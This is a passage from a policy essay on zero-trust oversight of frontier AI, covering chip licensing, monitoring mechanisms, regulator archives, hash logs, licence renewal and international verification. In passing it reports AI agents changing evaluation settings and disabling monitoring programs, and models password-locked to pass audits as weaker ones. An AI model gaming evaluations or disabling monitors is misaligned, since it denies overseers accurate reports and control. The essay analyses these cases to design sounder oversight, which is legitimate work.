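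Ansari found in May 2026 that Google rented out sealed machines, but no major model host offered attested inference through its ordinary service. Ansari expects such a service to take two to three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate one to five years for their stricter version, which encrypts weights from training onwards.

A lock on the chip works regardless of which model the chip is running. Under a scheme called offline licensing, each chip can perform a set number of operations and then slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. The owner can load the licence from a disk, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. The licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had moved to a prohibited country. Intel already sells some processor features in a similar way.

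Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their built-in software. That version would resist tampering poorly, and an owner who expected to lose a licence would have a strong reason not to install it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take longer. Even then, a licence covering 30 days of full use would let someone with eight chips ask a model many dangerous questions before it ran out. The licensing authority would also become an attractive target, like the decision point in NIST's model, because an intruder with its signing key could license any chip.

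Another proposal would limit how many chips can connect to each other. This makes sense for training but would barely affect inference, because one server is enough to run a copy of the model.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's survey is the broadest assessment of these tools. It covers twenty mechanisms and rates how ready each one is, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

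| Purpose | Commercial foundation in use | Not yet ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring:** record what happens | Token counts for each request; separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens; serving region; account identity and request tracing | Sorting workloads by which parts of the model they activate; energy use per request |
| **Verification:** show that the records are true | Signed tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved documents; visible reasoning | Attested hardware; mathematical proofs of inference; certificates for each output |
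| **Enforcement:** limit what happens | Access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; sandboxes; off-switches | None |

Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial foundation in use, but the bar for this is low. Companies count tokens for billing, and Ansari stresses that a working product is not necessarily a mechanism a regulator could rely on. Reports of capability tests qualify even though no company signs them in a way that outsiders can check. OpenAI had scheduled its testing platform for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

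Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person then rated seven of the mechanisms independently. They agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.53, or 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Ansari accepts that seven cases are too few to settle much. The second rater was more cautious on both disagreements, which concerned signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Adopting those two ratings would reduce the fifteen to thirteen.

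The results are much worse when Ansari considers which adversaries each mechanism would stop. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against two kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a model host | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Whoever runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A thief with a copy of the weights belongs in the bottom row. Most mechanisms depend on the honesty of whoever runs the model, and a state can run it on machines where nobody else's meters, filters or limits apply. Against a state, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: attested hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits. The rating for attested hardware assumes that vendors will finish it. Ansari rates rate limits partly effective because even a state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale.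 That rating seems generous if the state wants the model for its own use.

Retraining defeats any safeguard built into the weights. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or a provider's power to suspend a customer, can still work after retraining, but only while the thief depends on somebody else's platform. The second rater rechecked the readiness ratings, but apparently nobody rechecked the adversary ratings, so the exact counts are one researcher's judgement. The count of zero for states is easier to accept because it follows from who controls the machines.

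### The privacy cost of monitoring

People ask AI models about their health, their legal troubles and their unpublished work. Ansari argues that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of this monitoring European and American privacy laws allow. Google already logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models on its platform, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers.

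Reading prompts may help a model host catch customers who misuse its service, but the host never sees the prompts a thief gives a stolen copy. A government that justified such monitoring by the danger of theft would take privacy from millions of lawful users for almost no benefit.

The records a cloud provider keeps are less intrusive and more relevant. They show that a customer ran 800 chips for a month, but not what anyone asked the model. They can still reveal business plans, and any central collection of them would need its own protection. Screening them also produces false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections as a modest burden because only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, but there are far more customers for large-scale inference. Suppose 10,000 customers exceed a threshold and five of them run stolen models. If a test caught four of the five and wrongly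 flagged 1% of the rest, inspectors would visit about 104 customers, about 100 of them innocent.

Confidential computing might ease the conflict between oversight and user privacy, since a chip could prove which model it was running without exposing users' questions. But it could also hide a stolen model from the cloud provider. To prevent this, the provider would have to require an attestation identifying the model, and customers who want to keep their own models secret may object.

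### Thieves who rent and thieves who own

These rules work best against a thief who needs many chips, has to rent them, and can't easily pass as somebody else. Examples would be a criminal group that wanted to run thousands of agents from a commercial data centre, or a Chinese laboratory that relied on data centres in Singapore, which the November rule is meant to reach. Governments with little chip industry can use such rules too. Ansari observes that much of the world has no real leverage over training and can influence AI only where people deploy it.

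Some renters will escape these rules. Decentralised networks such as Petals can split a single request among strangers' machines in several countries, so each participant may know too little to report the customer. A thief can also rent from a provider in a country that requires no checks.

Customer checks, workload reports and deployment tiers all depend on a company that controls access to the chips, so they don't work against a thief who owns the chips. That thief could be a person with one server at home or a state with its own data centres, such as China's site at Horinger. Export controls can limit how many chips a foreign state buys in future, and tamper-resistant licensing could restrict chips that manufacturers have yet to build. Neither policy would stop the chips already in Horinger from running a stolen model.

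## Logs and filings that stay useful after a leak

A thief can steal the records left by customer checks, workload reports and incident reports, as well as model weights. Rose and colleagues list this among the threats to a zero-trust network. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-207*, a compliance catalogue, explains that stored monitoring data becomes a valuable target because it helps an attacker map the network and exploit it.

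A leak from a regulator's archive could do more harm than a leak of one company's logs, which describe a single network, because the archive's filings would describe the defences and most dangerous abilities of every frontier developer. Before requiring a document, a lawmaker who assumes breach therefore has to consider what would happen if it leaked.

### What developers must publish and what they must file

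California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect in January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's law in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing of the Illinois law to July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

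*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It sends reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, along with a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of its models.

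The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Both confidential filings are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot get them by request, but the exemption does not protect them from an intruder. The law addresses intrusion by requiring the office to guard reports on internal use and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. As written, this requirement does not cover an incident report about a public service. The state may also pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, each of which would then hold a copy.

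The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but is looser in places. California must "strongly consider" security risks before passing on a report, while New York "may consider" them. New York can also add filings later, such as the full framework. The act's exemption from public disclosure cites the section on publication where legislators seem to have meant the section on reporting. The quarterly risk summaries may therefore have weaker protection than they intended, though a court might well treat the citation as a drafting error.

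The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds yearly independent audits, and of these laws, its rules for audit documents come closest to assuming breach. The developer must show auditors unredacted material, but may require them to read it on the developer's premises and forbid them from copying or removing it. The developer keeps the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The state and the public receive redacted copies.

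The European Union asks for much more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives the EU's AI Office its whole framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's major risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of every security measure. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

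Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary. They must secure that data and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

| Law | The public gets | The government gets | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Framework; summaries of risk tests | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Exemption from records requests; need-to-know access to internal-use reports |
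| **New York** | Much the same | The same, plus owners and contacts | Exemption from records requests; access to internal-use reports for authorised staff |
| **Illinois** | Much the same, with the framework due from 2028; redacted audit report | Much the same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | As in California; full audit report stays with the developer |
| **EU code** | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; incident reports with causes | Duties to ask only for what is necessary, secure it and delete it |

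A thief who broke into the AI Office could therefore learn from one archive what might otherwise require breaking into each company. The archive may also grow quickly. The chairs wrote the code for 5 to 15 developers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the AI Act's training threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to narrow the rules.

The code's wording leaves some room to avoid this. Under the code, developers are to give the AI Office "access" to a model report, for instance through a secure channel that the office specifies. The office could perhaps read the most sensitive pages on the developer's own system without storing any of them.

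### Sorting the contents by the harm of exposure

A regulator can reduce the damage from a leak by publishing the material, collecting less of it, deleting it early, leaving it with the developer for inspection, or splitting it between holders. None of these methods suits every document. The choices below are inferences from what the laws require and what a thief could do with each document.

| Contents | What a thief gains | Treatment |
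|---|---|---|
| **Safety policies** | Very little | Publish by default |
| **Incident reports** | Possibly a working attack, until the developer fixes the flaw | File the basic facts at once and the technical cause after repair |
| **Dangerous-capability results** | A guide to which model is worth stealing; sometimes hazardous instructions | File the scores; leave transcripts and test questions with the developer |
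| **Security details** | Help in stealing the weights, perhaps for years | Leave with the developer; split any copy kept elsewhere |
| **User records** | Private conversations, business secrets and passwords | Collect less and delete early |

Safety policies are the easy case because a leak can't reveal anything the developer has already published. The three states have chosen publication, subject to redaction.

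The states and the EU ask for different amounts of detail in incident reports. On the state forms, developers give a date, the reason the event qualifies and a short plain statement, which would embarrass a company if leaked but wouldn't teach an attacker much. Under the EU code, they also report the causes, including the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Regulators can learn far more from these details, but so can anyone who wants to repeat the attack. The code already leaves the causes out of the initial report and lets developers add them as they become available. If the AI Office accepted the exact inputs only in the final report, which comes after the developer has taken corrective measures, a leak would mostly expose attacks that no longer worked on the developer's service.

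Regulators should keep the scores from dangerous-capability tests in their archive but leave the transcripts and test questions with the developer. They need the scores to compare one model with another. Five transcripts from a test of help with biological weapons may contain correct answers, and a thief who reads those doesn't need the model. If the questions leak, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then measures memory. Reuel and colleagues list preserving the integrity of evaluation data among the field's open problems. An inspector can read the transcripts and questions at the developer's offices and take away a judgement about them.

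Security details deserve the same treatment because, as the breach of CISA's chemical register made clear, a description of a site's weak points is useful to the people its security is meant to keep out. A regulator mainly needs to know which attackers a developer's security should stop, whether an inspector agrees that it would, and what remains to be fixed. It rarely needs to keep the developer's network diagram on its own server.

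User records are the hardest to justify holding. A regulator who wants to know how often people misuse a model can ask for counts. The code suggests that developers monitor use with privacy-preserving logs, but not that they send everyone's conversations to the AI Office. The developer's own copy can still leak, as Cursor's activity logs did, with passwords in them. But early deletion can hinder investigators, who may discover a theft after six months and find that the logs were kept for only 30 days. One compromise is to delete the text of conversations quickly and keep for longer a record of only which account connected, when, and how much data it moved.

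Deleting documents early lowers the chance that a breach exposes them. If an archive has a 5% chance of a breach each year, a document kept there for ten years has about a 40% chance of exposure (1 − 0.95^10), and one kept for six months has about 2.5%. Deletion also limits what a single intruder finds. The code calls for an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. An office that kept every version for ten years could therefore hold 20 versions for one model, while an office that deleted each version when the next arrived would hold only one.

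### Splitting a document between holders

The simplest way to split a file is to give each agency a different chapter, but a single chapter may still do harm if it leaks. A better method is to encrypt the whole file and divide the key among the agencies. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979, and a small version uses only a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7 and a randomly chosen slope is 3, which gives the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The regulator gets the point (1, 10), a court gets (2, 13) and an auditor gets (3, 16). Any two of them can recover the key by drawing the line through their points, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One of them alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

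In the earlier example, three holders each had a 5% yearly chance of a breach. The chance of at least one exposure in two years was 26% if each kept a full copy, and would be 10% with a single copy. If the key is divided among the three, a thief must breach at least two of them, and the chance of that in two years is 2.7%. The advantage shrinks if all three use the same supplier. The method is also slow, since two holders have to cooperate every time somebody wants to read the file. It suits a backup of a security plan better than a report that officials consult every week.

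### A hash that fixes a document without revealing it

Leaving documents with the developer creates a risk that it will alter them, and a company facing a lawsuit would have a motive to do so. The three states require a developer to keep unredacted text for five years, but the retention clauses don't specify how to verify that the text it produces in the fourth year matches the text from the first.

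A cryptographic hash can settle the question. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for SHA-256, a standard function. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing a single letter produces a completely different string. The calculation is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards or to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of a report has therefore committed itself to that exact report without publishing any of it.

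A hash can reveal a document's contents when outsiders can guess most of them. If the only unknown on a one-page form is a score from 0 to 100, anyone could fill in the form 101 ways, hash each version and see which result matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the document before hashing it. A guesser would then have to try every possible salt with every possible score, and a 256-bit salt has more possible values than any computer could search. The developer keeps the salt secret until somebody entitled to check the document needs it.

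Hashes also work with redaction. The developer can hash each paragraph with its own salt and then hash the list of results. It later publishes the permitted paragraphs with their salts, and only the hashes of the others. Readers can confirm that the published paragraphs belong to the committed report and that the text behind each redaction has not changed, but they cannot confirm that the developer had a good reason to remove it.

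### A public log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A hash on the developer's own website would be weak evidence because the developer could replace it. It needs to be somewhere neither the developer nor the regulator can change it unnoticed. The web already has a system like this.

When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a trusted company vouching that the site is the bank's. In 2011 an intruder at one such company, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, issued false certificates for Google and others. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, which puts certificates in public logs. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, although the logs don't stop a company from issuing them.

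Each log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. With four entries, the operator hashes each one, hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single value, the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two, and anyone with the third entry can use them to recompute the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only 20 hashes for a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged.

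An operator could still cheat by showing one log to the regulator and another to everyone else. Independent bodies therefore need to save the roots and compare them. If a university, a foreign regulator and a newspaper each kept a copy of the daily root, an intruder would have to deceive all three.

The log would leak a little information by design. Competitors might infer from a burst of entries that a company was filing incident reports. Developers could avoid this by submitting one combined hash every day, whether or not anything had happened.

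### One report, leaked and then altered

No AI law described above sets up such a log, so this example is hypothetical. A developer tests a model for its ability to help make a weapon, and the model completes 61 of 100 tasks. The law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 50.

1. On 3 March the developer adds a salt to its report, hashes the two together and enters the result in the public log.
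2. It sends the report and the salt to the regulator, who repeats the calculation to make sure that the entry matches. The regulator then stores the salt offline, away from the report.
3. The developer keeps the original and its own copy of the salt.
4. In June an intruder gets into the regulator's server.

Suppose first that the intruder copies the report and posts it online. No hash can restore its secrecy, which is why the transcripts should never have been in the file. But the leak doesn't change the score of 61 or the developer's obligation to provide the safeguards. Somebody then circulates a doctored version that gives the score as 91. An outside auditor hashes the original with the salt and finds that the result matches the entry of 3 March, while the doctored version gives a different hash. The auditor can then announce which version is real without releasing any more of the report.

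Suppose instead that the intruder posts nothing and changes 61 to 16 on the regulator's server. An alarm that looks for leaked documents would not go off, and an official who trusted the file would waive the safeguards. But the routine check fails because the altered report no longer matches the log. The auditor fetches the developer's original and confirms that it matches, and the regulator uses it to restore its own copy. If the developer's version had failed and the regulator's had matched, suspicion would fall on the developer. If both had failed, the regulator would know that it had lost the true report but could not rebuild it from the 64 characters in the log, which is the reason to keep an encrypted backup with a divided key.

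Hashes also remove much of the conflict between protecting a record from forgery and from exposure. A hundred organisations can hold a report's hash, and a thief who steals it learns nothing about the report.

Nobody can tell from the log whether the score was true on 3 March. A developer can commit to a false report as easily as to an honest one, and a model under test may interfere before anybody writes the report. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 several of its agents ran commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings. A commitment made after such interference would preserve the wrong result.

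Committing earlier helps somewhat. The developer could enter the hash of the test questions, scoring program and settings before the test starts, and a machine that the model cannot reach could record each result as it arrives. If the law required an entry before every run, it would also be harder to run a test ten times and report only the best run. A developer could still evade these checks by running a test in secret. Reuel and colleagues count verifiable audits among the unsolved problems, and hashes solve only the part of that problem that involves detecting changes to a record after it is made.

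### What a regulator loses by holding less

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 already favours companies too much. The AI Act does not define "strictly necessary", and a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. If regulators also gave up their archives for the sake of security, developers would have a new and credible reason to refuse them documents.

The worry is justified for some records. Suppose three developers have each seen agents disable a monitoring program in the same way. A regulator who holds all three incident reports may notice the pattern, but one who has to request each report may never think to ask. To make such comparisons, the regulator needs dates, incident types and test scores in its own archive, even though they might leak. It is much harder to think of a case where the regulator would need to compare network diagrams badly enough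 to justify keeping them on file.

Inspection also depends on the developer's cooperation, which may stop just when the regulator needs it. Article 78 sets a useful precedent in its rules for certain high-risk systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities have built for themselves. The technical documents stay on the authority's premises, but officials with the right security clearance can demand immediate access to them or a copy. A law could give AI regulators the same right over developers' security plans and transcripts. A public log would help regulators use that right, because they would know that a document existed, and when, before they asked for it.

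Holding model reports doesn't guarantee that the AI Office learns from them. A report that its staff never read may still inform an intruder who finds it. The code's chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 staff, and called for many more technical experts than it then had. A smaller archive that specialists study closely might leave the office better informed, but this depends on governments hiring the specialists, and it would be a mistake to cut the archive and then fail to hire them.

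### Kerckhoffs's principle and published safety details

One objection to publishing by default is that it educates attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle, which he set out for military ciphers in 1883, answers this by keeping only the key secret, because telegraph clerks, captured equipment and defectors would eventually reveal the rest.

The salted hash follows this principle exactly, since SHA-256 is public and only the salt is secret. A developer's security plan can follow it in part. Suppose a company publishes that two people must approve any transfer of weights and that its servers limit outgoing data. A thief who reads this still has to corrupt two people and move the weights out slowly. The names of those people, the passwords and the list of unrepaired flaws should stay secret, and the company can change most of them after a leak.

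The principle fits monitoring less well. A filter for pathogen requests works better if misusers don't know which phrases trigger it. Developers can disclose that the filter exists and how often it fails without describing the triggers. The three state laws allow them to withhold such details through redaction clauses that cover cybersecurity and public safety.

Companies could also use those clauses to hide weak security. If a company redacts its whole description of how it protects weights, the public can't tell whether the system is good. An inspector could find out by asking what a competent thief would gain from each redacted paragraph. The redaction is sound if the thief would gain a password or a name. But if the defence would collapse once anyone understood it, that weakness is a bigger problem than publication, since employees who leave the company will understand it too.

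## Repeated checks instead of one-time approval

A regulator who leaves sensitive documents with a developer has to keep going back to read them. Permission to run a model could similarly lapse unless the developer keeps showing that it deserves that permission. Regulators would then be following the NSA's principle of "never trust, always verify."

### A licence as an implicit trust zone

Suppose a regulator tests a model in January and licenses its developer to sell it. By December the developer has retrained the model twice, connected it to customers' bank accounts and increased the number of copies tenfold. The licence still covers the model, although the tests covered none of these changes. The licence has created an implicit trust zone, like the boarding area behind an airport's security screening, and the zone grows with each change the developer makes.

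Rose and colleagues recommend that a zero-trust network grant access for one session at a time. They write that the network could also run a new check during a session, for example when a set time passes, the user asks for another resource, somebody modifies a resource, or the system detects unusual activity.

NIST wrote only about networks, but each event has a counterpart in licensing. A licence could expire after six months. It could also specify the model version, permitted uses and maximum deployment, and require the developer to apply again before going beyond these terms. Retraining the model or having a serious incident would also trigger a review. To renew the licence, the developer would have to submit new test results, because a statement that nothing had changed would only repeat the old assurance.

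The right interval between tests depends on how long a regulator can tolerate not knowing that a model has become dangerous. Suppose a licensed model becomes dangerous at a random moment, perhaps because somebody publishes a better way to use it, and nothing prompts an early review. Yearly tests would find the problem after six months on average and quarterly tests after about six weeks, but quarterly tests would take four times the work. Neither schedule would restrain someone who stole the model and used it without a licence.

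### Approval regulation in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on test results. The proposal borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve each one at several stages.

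Before training starts, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training. If the model's abilities fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts, and the regulator may demand stronger security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator agree on what the finished model must demonstrate. Such lists can be long in aviation, where the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. The regulator then repeats a sample of the developer's tests, possibly without revealing which ones. A successful developer receives a "deployment card" stating the conditions for lawful use, and any other deployment is illegal.

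This is much closer to zero trust than a single approval, but the certificate does not expire. *Certified Safe* says that certifications "need not require regular renewal" because AI advances so quickly, presumably meaning that a newer model will soon replace the old one. That is plausible for a developer's flagship model, but less so for an older model that thousands of businesses have built into their products. Instead of renewal, the proposal relies on periodic tests, inspections and a power to suspend or revoke the certificate.

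An expiring licence lapses unless the regulator renews it, but a revocable certificate stays valid until the regulator finds a reason to withdraw it. If the regulator is understaffed, every developer with a certificate can carry on. American drug law once put regulators under similar pressure to act. A 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress did not extend this to 180 days until 1962.

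Neither design solves what *Certified Safe* calls model substitution, in which a developer shows the regulator one model and deploys another. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked" to imitate a weaker one unless the user supplies a password. Volkswagen did something similar, fitting 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. Repeating a test that the company can recognise achieves little, so some checks need to be unannounced and resemble ordinary use.

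### Least privilege for everyone with access

Repeated checks bring more outsiders into contact with sensitive material, which could make a leak more likely. Least privilege limits how much of it each outsider could expose. The access allocations below are inferences from what each party has to do.

| Party | Access it needs | Access it can do without | When access should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's staff** | Running the model and their own experiments | A copy of the weights | When they change projects or leave |
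| **Cloud hosts** | Encrypted weights and the machines that run them | The key to the weights; users' questions | When the contract ends |
| **Outside evaluators** | Answers from one version of the model | The weights; other models | When the test ends |
| **Auditors** | Unredacted documents and interviews with staff | Copies to take away | When they deliver their report |
| **Regulator** | Test scores and the right to run tests on the developer's premises | Its own copy of the weights | When it decides on the licence |

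Staff increasingly work through AI agents, which need limits of their own. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, rather than all the permissions of the employee who launched it. An intruder who hijacked the agent would then gain much less access.

The last row partly conflicts with *Certified Safe*, which gives the regulator full access to the trained model so that it can repeat any experiment the developer can perform. Officials could do this on the developer's machines to avoid creating another copy that could be stolen, but they would then rely on equipment controlled by the company they are checking. They could use their own software to compare the model's hash with one the developer had committed to earlier, although this would not prove that customers' questions go to the same model.

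### Ten days of testing without the weights

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to find out whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. The arrangement might work like this:

1. The developer opens accounts for two named testers on two registered laptops. The accounts reach one version of the model, with its refusals removed, and allow 2 million tokens a day between them for ten days.
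2. With every request, the system checks the tester, the laptop and the remaining allowance.
3. On the fourth day the testers ask whether extra training would make the model more dangerous. This needs separate approval. They send training examples to the developer, which trains a copy on its own machines and lets them question it for two days.
4. On the sixth day somebody tries a tester's password from an unknown computer. The system refuses and alerts both firms.
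5. After the tenth day the accounts stop working, even if nobody remembers to close them. The testers keep the scores, and the developer keeps the transcripts.

Automatic expiry would have helped against Philip Cummings's partners, who went on using credit bureaus' codes for two years after he left his job.

A thief who stole a tester's laptop and password might pass every check. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, the thief could get 200 answers a day from a model without safeguards before reaching the daily allowance. One of those answers might be enough to cause serious harm, although the developer could still cut off the thief's access.

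This security leaves the evaluator with weaker evidence. *Certified Safe* cites research to support the claim that a rigorous audit requires more than seeing a model's answers. Testers who need to examine the model's internal workings could do so at the developer's offices. After the release, they could also repeat some of their questions on the public version and compare the results. This might expose a crude substitution, but a subtle one could escape notice because model outputs vary at random.

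### The "Zero Trust AI Governance" framework of 2023

"Zero trust" has another meaning among campaigners. Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), opposes letting AI companies regulate themselves. It has three principles:

1. **Enforce existing laws now.** Agencies should apply the laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition to AI. The groups also want to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post.
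2. **Write bold, simple rules.** The government should ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. Companies should collect sensitive data only where a service strictly needs it. Dominant cloud providers should not own large commercial AI businesses.
3. **Make companies prove that their systems are not harmful.** Developers should document foreseeable harms and show that they comply with the law before release. Afterwards they should assess the effects on civil rights and privacy every year, with audits by independent parties who have full access to the data and to the system's programming interface.

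The framework compares this burden of proof to drug approval, in which about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market and monitoring continues afterwards. It offers the comparison as a guide, not necessarily as a call for an "FDA for AI". It cautions especially against rules that rely on audits by a company's own staff or contractors, arguing that these strengthen the largest companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

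The three groups distrust what companies say, whereas assume breach is the premise that no one can reliably keep a secret. Honesty and security are separate, so an honest company can still lose its model weights to a spy. The framework does not discuss stolen models, and proof that a product is harmless in normal use would reveal little about what a thief could do with it. Giving auditors full data access could even create new places for a leak unless they worked under limits like those in the table. Both approaches do favor collecting less personal data. The groups want this for privacy and competition, but it also leaves less for an intruder to take.

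### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and account for any deviations. A developer that fails to commission the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

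The audit covers only compliance with the section on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Since each developer writes its own framework, the auditor will largely check whether the company did what it said it would. A company that promises little could pass easily. Accountable Tech and its partners might also object that the company chooses and pays the auditor, despite the rules on independence.

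The same act contains something closer to an expiring licence. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, renewed every year. But the statement only identifies the company and its contacts, so renewing it involves no safety check. If Illinois made renewal depend on a satisfactory audit, that would be a form of repeated approval. It might also be legally risky. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), thinks the audit duty already leaves the act more exposed to a federal challenge than other states' AI safety laws.

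### Checks between rival states

A government can compel a domestic company to admit inspectors, but it cannot compel a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that this may prevent agreement, because a state that limits its own AI could fall behind a rival that only pretends to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two basic checks. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, and they can rerun a computing job to confirm that the chips did what their owner declared.

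Inspectors need to rerun only a sample. If a state has falsified 1% of the jobs it declared, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false job (1 − 0.99^300). The difficulty is finding a suitable computer for the reruns. The inspected state could rig its own machines to return the expected answer, but it would not want to send its model to a rival's machines. A possible compromise is a machine that both sides have examined, kept in a jointly guarded room, that reports only whether the results match.

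An honest job may give slightly different results when rerun, and either side may have hidden a backdoor in the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines options for both problems, and ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Whistleblowers matter because rerunning jobs cannot reveal chips that a state never declared.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a neutral device into each chip to verify that the chip had followed agreed rules without exposing the owner's secrets. The device would sit inside an enclosure meant to withstand tampering by a highly motivated state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which these devices only verify compliance. If a state failed to prove its compliance, the others would retaliate, probably in part by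 abandoning the rules too.

Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a proposed hardware device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Today's protected chips depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would replace those components with one purpose-built device that accepts questions and returns answers. States could then make commitments about who may use a model and where it runs, and check each other's compliance. If the weights had never existed outside the modules, counting the modules would also give an upper limit on the number of copies.

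The finished module is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that making it tamper-resistant against states would by itself take 18 months to four years. Someone would also have to hold the keys. In existing systems this is usually the manufacturer, and a state would be unlikely to accept a manufacturer based in its rival's territory. The module could not stop anyone from distilling the model through its answers, or reveal a second model that a state had trained in secret.

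### Subverting the decision-maker

All these schemes depend on whoever makes the decision. Rose and colleagues warn that in a zero-trust network, an administrator who can edit the decision point's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes, and an intruder who takes control of the decision point can let anyone in. A licensing agency has the same weakness. A company could bribe an official, a politician could apply pressure, or an intruder could change the date on an expired licence.

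NIST's remedy is to configure the decision point properly, monitor it, and log and audit every change to its settings. A regulator could require two officials from separate offices to sign each renewal, record it in a tamper-evident log, and have an outside body review a sample of decisions. These measures would make corruption harder to hide, but they would not help much if both officials had been deceived. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement and, during certification, concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

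An attacker may also gain by stopping decisions. Rose and colleagues point out that when the decision point goes down, users cannot reach the resources behind it. If licences expired during a cyberattack on the regulator or a budget crisis, lawful AI services would have to shut down one after another. But if every licence renewed itself in an emergency, a developer that expected a refusal would benefit from the disruption. A short automatic extension could let existing services continue at their current size while forbidding new uses. NIST suggests running the decision point in several places, and a second agency that could grant extensions would serve the same purpose.

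### The work of constant checking

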